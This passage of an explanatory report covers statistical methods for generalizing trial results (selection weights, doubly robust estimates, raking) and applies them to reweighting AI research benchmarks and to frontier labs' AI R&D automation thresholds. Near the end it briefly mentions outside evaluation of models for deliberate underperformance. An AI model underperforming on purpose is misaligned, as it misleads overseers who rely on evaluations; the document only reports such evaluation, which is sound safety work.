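Standardization becomes impractical with many features, since ten yes-or-no features already define 1,024 groups. Researchers can instead estimate one number for each patient, the probability that someone with those features is in the trial. They usually do this with logistic regression, which fits the log odds of being in the trial to the patients' features. They then count each trial patient w times:

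- To generalize, w = 1 / P(S = 1 | X)
- To transport, w = P(S = 0 | X) / P(S = 1 | X)

Here X stands for the patient's features, and S is 1 for people in the trial and 0 for people in the target population who are not in the trial.

If the target in the example is 10,000 people, including the 1,000 in the trial, a younger person's selection probability is 800 / 5,000 = 0.16 and an older person's is 200 / 5,000 = 0.04. The weights are 6.25 and 25, so each age group counts as 5,000 people and the average effect is again 6 points. If the 10,000 people were all outside the trial, the second formula would give the same weights, 5,000 / 800 and 5,000 / 200.

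Unequal weights make an estimate less precise because it relies heavily on a few patients. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 weighted patients have an effective sample size of (sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 640, where w is each patient's weight.

Researchers can also use weights to correct for people who leave a trial early. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* applies a trial's results to populations in Zambia and South Africa. It multiplies each participant's selection weight by a weight for dropout.

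### Combining weights with predictions

A third approach is to predict outcomes. Researchers use the trial to fit a model, m(X), of how patients with given features do under a treatment, then average its predictions over the target. A doubly robust estimate adds a correction based on the selection weights. Elliott, Carrol and colleagues, in *Using Synergies between Survey Statistics and Causal Inference to Improve Transportability*, describe versions that take this form:

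average outcome in target = average of m(X) over the target + weighted average of (Y − m(X)) over the trial

Y is a trial patient's actual outcome, so Y − m(X) is the model's error for that patient. Researchers do the calculation once for the treatment and once for the control, then subtract the control result from the treatment result.

Suppose the model ignores age and predicts that 11.6% of all treated patients will die, which is the trial average. Its error is −1.6 points for younger patients and +6.4 for older ones. With the correct weights, these errors average +2.4 points, and adding that to the prediction gives the correct 14%. If the model is correct but the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each age group, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate. The estimate is therefore right if either the model or the weights are right, but it stays at 11.6% if both ignore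 age.

### What the corrections assume

All these methods require data on every feature that both differs between the trial and the target and changes the treatment's effect. Huitfeldt and colleagues give the example of codeine, whose side effects may differ between Norway and Japan because a gene that affects how people process the drug varies between the two countries. Researchers could adjust for this difference if they knew each person's version of the gene, but not if they compared only age and sex. Weighting usually relies on a stronger assumption, that similar people in the trial and the target would have the same outcomes both with and without the treatment. Huitfeldt and colleagues argue that this assumption goes well beyond what clinical scientists have traditionally thought necessary.

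The available records limit which features researchers can adjust for. Ling and colleagues describe a project that applied the results of ten addiction trials to patients across the United States. It adjusted for nine features, such as age, employment and number of previous treatments, partly because both the trial data and the patient data included them.

The methods also require overlap, meaning every kind of person in the target population must have some chance of being in the trial. If a trial includes only people with a body mass index above 35, no weighting can make its participants represent people with an index of 28. A prediction model can produce an estimate for those people, but the estimate depends on the assumption that the pattern above 35 continues below 35.

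Finally, the treatment and the outcome must mean the same thing in the trial and in the target population. Ling and colleagues give the example of home COVID-19 tests, which people take under supervision in a trial but otherwise take alone. Unsupervised users are more likely to get false negatives, and reweighting the participants would not correct for this.

### From an HIV trial to the US population

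The best-known application is a 2010 study by Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart. They used data from ACTG 320, a trial of 1,156 people with HIV that tested adding a protease inhibitor to two older drugs. Cole and Stuart used national surveillance data to weight the participants to resemble people newly infected with HIV in the United States. *Opportunities for, and complexities of, using real-world data* (Stuart, 2019) gives the results as hazard ratios, the rate of AIDS or death with the protease inhibitor divided by the rate without it.

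| Weighted by | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original trial) | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.77 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.39 to 1.17 |
| Sex | 0.53 | 0.34 to 0.82 |
| Race | 0.46 | 0.29 to 0.72 |
| Age, sex and race | 0.57 | 0.33 to 1.00 |

The estimated reduction in the rate fell from 49% to 43%, a small change compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The interval became about 30% wider on the log hazard ratio scale, roughly as if the trial had lost 40% of its participants.

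Nobody observed the true effect in the whole US population, so this study cannot show whether the weights brought the estimate closer to it. The weights also left out the CD4 count, a measure of how much HIV has damaged the immune system. The trial enrolled people with low counts, while newly infected people usually have higher ones. *Generalizing trial evidence to target populations in non-nested designs* (2021) addresses part of this problem in its analysis of ACTG 320. It represents the target population with patients from a large US cohort who had counts below 200 and had not yet received combination therapy.

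### Energy savings at 111 sites

Allcott had a better opportunity to test these corrections, because the same program ran as a randomized trial at 111 sites. The company Opower mailed households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. The trials covered 8.6 million US households. Allcott used data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the other 101, then compared the predictions with the actual saving.

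| Average for the later 101 sites | Electricity saved |
|---|---|
| Actual | 1.26% |
| Predicted from the first ten sites, unadjusted | 1.67% |
| Predicted, with households reweighted | 1.66% |
| Predicted, with a linear adjustment | 1.92% |

Reweighting barely helped, and the linear adjustment made the error about 60% larger. At the first ten sites, homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes. These homes were more common at the later sites, so the adjustment raised the prediction when it should have lowered it. For a national program, the adjusted predictions would have overstated first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

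The household data missed much of what made the early sites unusual. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentalist areas tended to join first, and their customers responded more. Many companies began with heavy users, who had more to save, before expanding. For-profit companies mostly joined later and achieved smaller savings. Even so, the company features Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites. Overlap was also poor, since 61 of the 101 later sites fell outside the range of the first ten on these features.

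Sampling sites at random, as Brunswik recommended for test situations, would have given a much more accurate estimate. The estimate from the first ten sites differed from the average of all 111 by 0.36 percentage points. Savings varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the average of two randomly chosen sites would typically be off by about 0.32 points.

Allcott does not recommend giving up randomized trials to reach more typical sites. At the first ten sites, simple before-and-after comparisons put the saving at 2.9%, while the trials showed it was 1.67%. That error was larger than the error from applying the trials' results to the later sites. But Degtiar and Rose cite evidence that, in other settings, an unrepresentative trial can be more biased than a non-randomized study of the right population.

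### Checks in medicine

Medical researchers can rarely repeat a trial many times, but they can check their weights by comparing patients who got the same treatment in different trials. *Bridged treatment comparisons* (2022) does this with two HIV trials, ACTG 175 and the later ACTG 320, which both gave some patients the same type of two-drug treatment. If the weights worked, the two-drug patients from ACTG 175 would do as well after weighting as those from ACTG 320. They still did better, though by less than before weighting.

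Adding CD4 counts to the weights did not solve the problem, probably because the older trial had no patients with the lowest counts. The analysts therefore restricted the comparison to people with counts between 50 and 300. They estimated that taking three drugs instead of one lowered the one-year risk by 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 33. The restriction improved the overlap, but the estimate no longer covers the patients with the most damaged immune systems.

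Elliott and colleagues made a similar check on PAC-Man, a trial of a heart-monitoring catheter with 1,013 patients in British intensive care units. Their target population was patients who had received the catheter in ordinary care. Of these patients, 41% were in teaching hospitals, compared with 22% in the trial. Selection weights changed the estimated effect on hospital deaths by 4.5 percentage points, and a method based on predicted outcomes changed it by 11.1. Both adjustments reversed the sign of the estimated effect, although every interval included zero.

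Elliott and colleagues knew the outcomes of patients in ordinary care, so they could test one of their assumptions. Even after adjustment, patients who received the catheter in the trial seemed to do better than similar patients in ordinary care, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.16). If trial patients who did not receive the catheter had no such advantage, the prediction-based estimate of 6.8 points would become about 15.

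### When a correction is worse than none

Critics can cite Allcott's linear adjustment as a case where correcting for measured features increased the error. The HIV results show how this can happen when researchers have data on only some of the relevant features. Weighting by race alone moved the hazard ratio from 0.51 to 0.46, while weighting by age, sex and race moved it the other way, to 0.57. If 0.57 is closest to the truth, an analyst who knew only the participants' race would have been more accurate by not weighting the result.

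Extreme weights can also make an estimate useless. Suppose the invented drug trial had enrolled 990 younger patients and only 10 older. Each older patient would need a weight of 500, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40. One unexpected death among those ten patients could change the result substantially.

Researchers often limit the largest weights to prevent this. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine* trims its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, and *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control* truncates selection probabilities below 1%. In the drug example, raising the older patients' selection probability to 1% would lower their weight from 500 to 100 and increase the effective sample size to about 290. The estimate would be more stable, but older patients would count as a sixth of the target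 instead of half. The estimated effect would be 8.7 points instead of 6, so much of the original bias would remain.

Defenders of these methods recommend sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the answer would change if an assumption were wrong. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* deals with features that researchers recorded in the trial but not in the target. In the simplest case, the correction is

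change in effect = b × (share of target with the feature − share of trial with it)

where b is how much larger the effect is for people with the feature. Suppose the drug lowers the death rate by 5 points more in patients with no other serious illness, who make up 90% of both age groups in the trial. If they make up between 50% and 80% of the target, the estimate of 6 points falls to between 4 and 5.5.

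Researchers can calculate how strong an unrecorded feature would have to be to change the conclusion. A feature that adds 10 points to the drug's effect would have to be 60 percentage points less common in the target population than in the trial to reduce the 6-point effect to zero. Doctors may be able to judge whether such a feature is plausible, even without data on it.

A similar calculation can cover people the trial excluded. Suppose the 6-point estimate applies only to patients under 80, and a fifth of the people who will receive the drug are 80 or older. If the effect on them could be anything from 5 points of harm to 10 points of benefit, the average effect on everyone is between 3.8 and 6.8 points. The width of that range depends on what researchers assume about the older patients, because the trial has no data on them.

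## Reweighting a set of AI research tasks

An evaluator can apply the same corrections to a benchmark by treating each task as a patient and the filters used to select tasks as the enrollment rules. The features that replace age and CD4 count are how long the task takes a person, how messy it is, how much computing it needs, whether a program can score it, and which phase of research it belongs to. The outcome is whether the agent succeeds. If long tasks make up half of a company's research but only 13% of the task set, each long task in the set has to count for more.

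Reweighting a set of tasks requires data on more features than reweighting the patients in a clinical trial. A trial measures the difference between two groups, so a feature that changes both groups' results equally cancels out. For example, if smokers are 5 percentage points more likely to die whether or not they take the drug, a trial with too few smokers will understate the death rate but still give the right effect. An agent's success rate is measured without a control group, so these features don't cancel out. The evaluator therefore needs data on any feature that makes tasks harder for the agent and also affects which tasks pass the filters.

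Comparing two agents on the same tasks is closer to a trial. If corrupt files lower both agents' success rates by 10 percentage points, a benchmark with only clean files still correctly measures the gap between them.

### The 1,000 tasks again

In the invented population, the filters kept 100 of the 200 clean short tasks (success probability 0.8), 20 of the 200 clean long tasks (0.5), 30 of the 300 messy short tasks (0.5) and none of the 300 messy long tasks (0.2).

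Each tested task should be weighted by the total number of tasks of its kind divided by the number of that kind tested. The weights are 200 / 100 = 2 for clean short tasks, 200 / 20 = 10 for clean long ones and 300 / 30 = 10 for messy short ones. The agent's 80, 10 and 15 successes then count as 160, 100 and 150, or 410 out of 700. The score falls from 0.70 to 0.586, which is the correct score for the 70% of the work that the test covered.

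Fifty of the tested tasks now carry 500 of the 700 units of weight. This reduces the effective sample size from 150 tasks to 700² / 5,400, or about 91, by the formula used for the drug trial. With one attempt per task, the 95% interval for the corrected score is about 0.48 to 0.69.

A claim about hours depends on even fewer tasks. If long tasks take ten hours and short ones take one, the 20 clean long tasks need a weight of 100 each, and the effective sample size drops to about 31. *PowerBench* (2026) had a similar problem when it weighted 24 language models by how much people use them. One model received 40% of the weight, which cut the effective number of models to 5.3. The paper kept that model in its main results because people used it that much, but repeated every weighted result without it. An evaluator could likewise report results with and without the most heavily weighted research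 tasks.

### The tasks nobody tested

The task set contains no messy long tasks, so reweighting it cannot represent the 300 that are messy and long. The agent would complete 410 of the 1,000 tasks if it failed all 300 and 710 if it completed them all, so its overall success rate is between 0.41 and 0.71, before allowing for sampling error. The range is wider for hours, from 0.24 to 0.78, because messy long tasks account for more than half of the hours.

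Messy long tasks are probably no easier than clean long ones or messy short ones. The agent completes half of the tasks in each of those two groups, so this assumption lowers the upper limit of the range to 0.56. METR found that success falls with both length and messiness, which supports the assumption, although none of METR's tasks were as messy as most research.

A prediction model would give a single number. Messiness lowers the success rate on short tasks from 0.8 to 0.5. If it also lowers the rate on long tasks by 0.3, the agent's success rate will be 0.20 on messy long tasks and 0.47 overall. If it instead lowers the rate on long tasks by the same proportion as on short ones, those figures will be 0.31 and 0.50. The tested tasks fit both models equally well. Both would be too optimistic if messiness and length together lower success more than either model predicts, for example because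 an agent that misreads a vague goal then spends ten hours on the wrong problem.

It is better to test some of the missing tasks, even if people have to set them up and grade them by hand. Suppose the evaluator draws 30 messy long tasks at random and the agent completes 6. The overall estimate is then 0.41 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.47. Its squared standard error is the sum, over the four kinds of task, of

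share² × p(1 − p) / n

where p is the success rate on that kind of task and n is the number tested.

| Kind of task | Share of population | Tested | Successes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and short | 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 0.00006 |
| Clean and long | 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 0.00050 |
| Messy and short | 0.3 | 30 | 15 | 0.00075 |
| Messy and long | 0.3 | 30 | 6 | 0.00048 |

The total is 0.00179, so the standard error is 0.042 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.55. That is still wide, but the estimate now has a known error, whereas the earlier range of 0.41 to 0.71 was based on no evidence about a third of the work. The evaluator can also use the table to decide what to test next. Another 100 clean short tasks would leave the standard error at 0.042, while another 30 messy short ones would lower it to 0.038.

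### When only the totals are known

A company might know that half its research tasks are long and 60% are messy without knowing how many are both. Survey statisticians handle this with raking, which adjusts the weights until the weighted sample matches each known total.

*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) uses raking to check maps of air pollution. Germany had 503 stations measuring nitrogen dioxide, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution is harder to predict in cities, so checking a map against the stations exaggerates its average error across the country. Brenning and Suesse weighted the stations to match the country's terrain, population density and distances from the nearest station. The estimated error was typically 15% to 35% lower than with other methods, but the effective sample size was only 63.

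Nobody knows the map's true error at every point in Germany, but in simulations where it was known, the same kind of weighting removed nearly all the bias, as long as the test predictions covered every kind of place. To get that coverage, Brenning and Suesse hid the stations around a test location, which made the prediction as hard as one in a remote area. An evaluator could similarly make clean research tasks messier by deleting definitions or putting corrupt files back in, although artificial mess may differ from real mess.

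Raking can also reveal that a kind of task is missing. In the 1,000-task example, every messy task in the test is short. Giving messy tasks 60% of the weight therefore gives short tasks at least 60%, when they should have 50%. No set of positive weights can match both totals, so the calculation fails and alerts the evaluator to the problem. If messy long tasks were only a tenth of the work, the totals could match and the evaluator would get no warning.

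### What evaluators have reweighted so far

No published estimate of AI's ability to do AI research appears to reweight benchmark tasks to match the work of real researchers. The closest examples cover other kinds of work.

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran AI models on GDPval, a benchmark of 220 professional tasks, five from each of 44 occupations, to estimate the value of the models' output per unit of energy. They weighted each occupation by its sector's share of GDP and its own share of the sector's employment, so that small occupations don't count as much as large ones. But each occupation's score still depends on only five tasks. If a model succeeds on half of an occupation's tasks, its score on five chosen at random has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The weights also don't correct for any bias in how GDPval chose the tasks within each occupation.

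In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic weighted usage data by working time. To calculate an occupation's "effective AI coverage", it multiplied Claude's success rate on each task by the task's share of a worker's time, then added the results. Data entry workers have one of the highest scores even though people use Claude for only two of their nine tasks, because one of the two takes up most of their day.

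These weights do not correct for which tasks users give Claude or how much they help it. In the same report, the success rate for requests that customers' software sent to Claude fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. For conversations in the Claude app, Anthropic's trend line reaches 50% at about 19 hours. People in a conversation can correct Claude as it works, which may explain much of the difference, but the two groups also choose different tasks. Like OpenAI's logs, the data lack the tasks that users kept for themselves, and weighting by time does not add them.

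The choice of cut-offs can matter more than the weights. *Working with AI* (2025) combined chatbot usage data with O\*NET's ratings of how important each task is to a job. When a task had to account for 1% of chatbot activity to count, almost no workers had half of their importance-weighted tasks in the data, but with a cut-off of 0.01%, almost all did.

Changing the mix of ordinary test questions has had modest effects on models' scores. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) scored 15 open models on English questions sampled in four ways, including one based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each model's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.5 to 5.3 percentage points. The top two models swapped places between the random mix and the Chatbot Arena mix. This is weak evidence that reweighting research tasks would matter as little, because all four mixes came from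 existing benchmark questions. The invented example shows a larger change because its filters removed most of the harder tasks.

In two other projects, the researchers knew exactly what they were weighting towards. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different writing styles, and some rewrites failed. Failures depended on difficulty, so the researchers weighted the remaining questions to restore the original mix of easy and hard ones, which they could do because models had already answered the originals. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) weighted the prompts of one coding benchmark by how closely their text resembled the prompts of a second, to predict a model's score on the second. For AI research, nobody has agents' results on the dropped tasks or a full set of task descriptions to compare with.

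Some benchmarks weight tasks by value instead. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) reports scores weighted by the human time each office task takes and its estimated price. These weights change what the score measures but don't make the tasks representative. Under time weighting, a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task, even if the filters removed nearly every other ten-hour task. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) recommends that evaluators state where their weights came from.

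Outsiders can reweight a set of tasks only if its builders publish the result on each task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should be standard practice and provides a public collection of 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 benchmark items.

### Where the weights could go wrong

The most basic problem is the lack of data on how much of the work each task makes up. Epoch AI's list names more than sixty tasks but does not include the hours researchers spend on each. OpenAI's November report has a section on how its researchers spend their time, and a breakdown by kind of task would be a good source of weights for OpenAI, though perhaps not for other companies.

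Rough estimates of the shares may still be good enough. Suppose messy long tasks could be from 20% to 40% of the population in the example, with the other kinds in their original proportions. The overall success rate would then be between 0.43 and 0.51. That range is much narrower than the range of 0.41 to 0.71 that came from not testing those tasks. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore probably test the missing kind of task before refining the shares.

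Giving every entry on a list equal weight is riskier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains why with a theoretical model in which an AI system's knowledge is a set of points on a line and users' questions fall anywhere on it. Questions in wide gaps between points are harder, and more of users' questions fall in those gaps. A benchmark with one item per gap gives wide and narrow gaps equal weight. If the points are scattered at random, the system looks twice as reliable on this benchmark as it is for users. Testing one task from each entry on Epoch AI's list could cause a similar error if agents do worst on the entries that take up most of researchers' time.

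Creating tasks from a catalogue can also reintroduce filters. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) started with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and used GPT-4 to remove the 37% on which language models seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of the time. It then produced six examples of each task it kept and asked workers whether they were realistic and representative. The examples also had to be self-contained, unlike much real work.

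The company's staff and the benchmark's builders may also judge messiness differently. In the invented population, the agent's true success rate is 0.62 on the 500 short tasks, of which 200 are clean and 300 are messy. Suppose the staff are so used to messy work that they label half of the messy tasks clean, while the benchmark's builders label theirs correctly. The weights would then be based on 350 clean tasks instead of 200, and the estimate would rise to 0.71. Having the same people rate both sets, without knowing which set a task came from, would reduce this error.

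Tasks can differ even when they are labelled consistently. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* gives the example of a study that samples routine legal files but makes a claim that also covers novel and urgent files with the same label. Similarly, a "short and messy" task could be fixing an undocumented script in a benchmark but settling a dispute about a surprising result in a company. More detailed features would separate these tasks, but each added feature divides the sample further. In Brenning and Suesse's simulations with clustered stations, the effective sample size fell from 58% of the actual sample size with a few broad categories to 13% with many narrow ones.

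### When the work changes

Weights based on last year's records may no longer match the current work, because automation changes the mix of tasks. Suppose agents take over all the clean short tasks in the example, and the next log covers only what people still do. The agent's measured ability would fall from 0.47 to 0.39 just because people had started to use it. The same drop occurs when a test builder removes those tasks for being too easy. If automation instead lets the company do five times as many clean short tasks, and the log covers all the work, the agent's success rate would rise to 0.62. An evaluator who wants to measure a trend in the agent's ability should keep the weights from one base year and report the current mix separately.

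The standard of comparison may change too. Zeinali and colleagues found that the model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the work of professionals who used AI about half as often as it matched or beat the work of professionals working alone. A company whose researchers all use agents may therefore expect more from a finished task than it did before they used them.

Developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can score, so an estimate based only on such tasks can be too high. Suppose half of the tasks in each of the three tested groups need a human judge, and the agent's success rate on them is 20 percentage points lower than on the tasks a program can score. Those groups are 70% of the work, so the weighted estimate would be too high by 0.07. Neither better records nor weighting can remove this error, because every tested task in the three groups has automatic scoring.

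Usage logs avoid some of this but need two corrections, because researchers delegate only some of their tasks and a classifier can judge the outcome of only some of those. Ulichney and Coston derive a method that makes both corrections, in its simplest form by multiplying two weights. If a kind of task is 10% of delegated work but 20% of all research, it gets a weight of 2, and if the classifier could judge only half of those sessions, the weight doubles to 4. In tests on hospital records, their full method estimated a prediction model's true error more accurately than methods that made only one of the corrections. It assumes that, among sessions with the same recorded features, those with clear and unclear outcomes succeed equally often. That is doubtful for research, where an outcome may be unclear because the agent's answer was poor.

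### Drawing tasks from a complete log

A company could avoid most of these problems by logging every research task, including those that people do themselves, and drawing tasks at random from the log for an agent to attempt separately. For each task, it would save the code, data and instructions as they were when the task began.

Tasks can have different chances of selection, as long as every task has some chance and the company knows what it is. Suppose the company draws one in five short tasks and one in ten long ones from the 1,000, because long tasks cost more. It would test 100 short tasks, each with a weight of 5, and 50 long ones, each with a weight of 10. The weighted score would average 0.47, the true value, with a 95% margin of about 0.08. The filtered benchmark also had 150 tasks, but its score was 0.70. The random sample is more expensive because its tasks would take humans 600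 hours instead of 330.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give developers a method for deciding when the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is low enough to stop testing. If the test tasks differ from future use, the method weights each new failure by the task's probability in future use divided by its probability in the test. This ratio must be known and have an upper limit. A developer can guarantee a limit of 10 by drawing a tenth of the test tasks from the same mix as future use. A benchmark's filters give no such guarantee, because the ratio is unknown for tasks that pass the filters and has no upper limit for tasks that can't. The paper's experiments sampled tasks uniformly, so they did not test the weighting.

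The company would also have to grade tasks that have no answer key. Paying experts to grade every attempt would be too expensive, but a language model could grade them all while experts grade a random subsample. The company could then correct the model's average grade on all attempts by subtracting the model's average error on the subsample, as in a doubly robust estimate.

Suppose the company draws 400 tasks with equal probability and the model passes 60% of the agent's attempts. Experts grade 100 of those attempts, failing 15 that the model passed and passing 2 that it failed. The correction is (2 − 15)/100 = −0.13, so the estimate is 0.60 − 0.13 = 0.47. Its standard error is about 0.042, the same as if experts had graded 140 attempts and the model's grades weren't used.

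In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to nonrandom samples. They combined human ratings of AI outputs from an unrepresentative sample with ratings from a language model imitating particular kinds of people. In simulations, their intervals remained reliable under more sampling bias than those of existing methods. The researchers still had to assume that similar people would rate similar outputs the same way in the sample and in the target population.

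Automatic grading saves expert time but requires more runs. In Li and colleagues' experiments on coding sessions, one version of their method cut the number of reliable labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. This is a good trade when an agent's attempt costs a few dollars and an expert needs a day to grade it, but a poor one for a three-week training run, where the computing costs far more than the grading.

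Logging would require researchers to record small decisions that they now make in conversation, and someone would have to decide where one task ends and the next begins. The saved files must also exclude anything that reveals how the researcher solved the problem. A company could start by logging one team's work for a month, which would at least show how many of the team's tasks are of a kind that no benchmark includes.

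## What the bias means for safety decisions

An error of 23 percentage points in estimating the share of research an agent can do matters for safety if it changes what a company does next. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for AI-driven research and the precautions that go with them. The companies use task results to judge how close their models are to these thresholds, so selection bias can affect their decisions even though none of the thresholds is defined as a score on a set of tasks.

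### How three companies define the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, 8 July version) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. And it must be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

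Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing and better methods each multiply a model's effective computing power by 3 in a normal year, so together they multiply it by 9. At double the rate of progress, it would be multiplied by 81 in a year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity.

The July revision also made clear that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose good ideas became so scarce that the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but with AI it stayed constant. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, even though AI had doubled the rate compared with a world without it. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to turn into something measurable.

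OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

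Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

| Company | Main evidence | What must follow |
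|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Observed or expected rate of progress, and a judgement about its cause | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI | Capability tests and expert assessments | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Google | Early-warning tests, expert assessments and its own research speed | Stronger protection of the model's weights, and a safety case before public release or high-risk internal use |

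A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google recommends its second-highest listed level of security for acceleration and its highest for automation, but thinks the highest level would work only if the whole industry adopted it.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Anthropic's policy has no automatic halt. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It makes a similar promise if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. A company with close rivals that are less careful would meet neither condition.

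The companies also judge for themselves whether they have reached their thresholds. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement. When a company evaluates itself, others may not notice that an unusual set of tasks has shaped the result.

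### How Anthropic's assessment changed in 2026

In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. One problem was that the model had saturated Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer rule out the capability. METR also published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make.

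By August, when Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), it was "less confident" in its position than before, according to SiliconANGLE. The company thought AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

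In its November review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

A figure of 1.97 is so close to 2 that even a small selection bias could determine whether the estimate falls above or below 2. If progress on checkable tasks has sped up 1.97 times but progress on the rest of research has sped up only 1.4 times, weighting the two equally would lower the figure to about 1.7. But if the tests were saturated, the true acceleration on checkable tasks could already be above 2.

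In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that one day earlier the company had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the assessment covers a single model and the announcement covers where the company expects its research to go.

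Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI R&D threshold. If no current model crosses it, the November announcement may not trigger that requirement yet. Anthropic can still invite reviewers voluntarily, as it did with METR.

Anthropic based its November decision on expected progress, and a selection bias that grows over time could have made the acceleration look larger than it is.

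### The work that remains

A simple formula converts a share of automated work into a speed-up. If all tasks take equal time and automated tasks take none, research speeds up by at most

1 / (1 − a)

where a is the share of tasks automated. In the 1,000-task example, the agent's true share is 0.47, so a project of 100 equal one-hour tasks would still need 53 hours of human work. The speed-up is 100 / 53, or about 1.9 times. The biased share of 0.70 leaves only 30 hours, for a speed-up of 3.3 times. An evaluator looking for a doubling of research speed would therefore get the wrong answer from the filtered tasks.

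Further speed-up depends mainly on reducing the remaining human work, because doing the automated tasks faster would save almost no more time. Suppose the agent takes a tenth of the human time on those tasks instead of none. The project then takes 57.7 hours, a speed-up of 1.7 times. Making the agent another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only to 1.9, while halving the 53 hours of human work would raise it to 3.2. If the filters removed mostly work that agents cannot do, a benchmark contains little information about the tasks that matter most for the speed-up.

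This ceiling can be too low because researchers can change how they work. In the near-duplicate project, the researcher spent time choosing a definition. With cheap agents, she could instead have twenty definitions tested overnight on small models and keep the best one. Agents can also help with tasks that people still lead, though the formula assumes these take as long as before.

An estimate of how much AI speeds up research labour can also be too high as a guide to AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as labour. In a simple model by Cotra, AI improves through more training compute and better methods, and finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If labour and computing for experiments are about equally important, doubling the rate at which researchers find better methods takes four times the labour. Doubling the rate of overall progress through labour alone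 takes more, because better methods are only part of that progress. Cotra estimates that labour would have to speed up about 4 to 9 times at first. Because good ideas get harder to find, the speedup needed today may be nearer 10 times. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff have informally reported, but Cotra considers the estimate very uncertain.

Anthropic's example assumes that computing and methods contributed equally to progress before AI began to help. Under that assumption, if labour speeds up L times and computing grows as before, overall progress becomes (1 + √L) / 2 times as fast, ignoring the growing scarcity of ideas. The table applies this formula to the agent in the 1,000-task example and to the later, better agent that completed 75% of all tasks and 93% of the filtered ones.

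| Share automated | Labour speed-up | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, all tasks: 0.47 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
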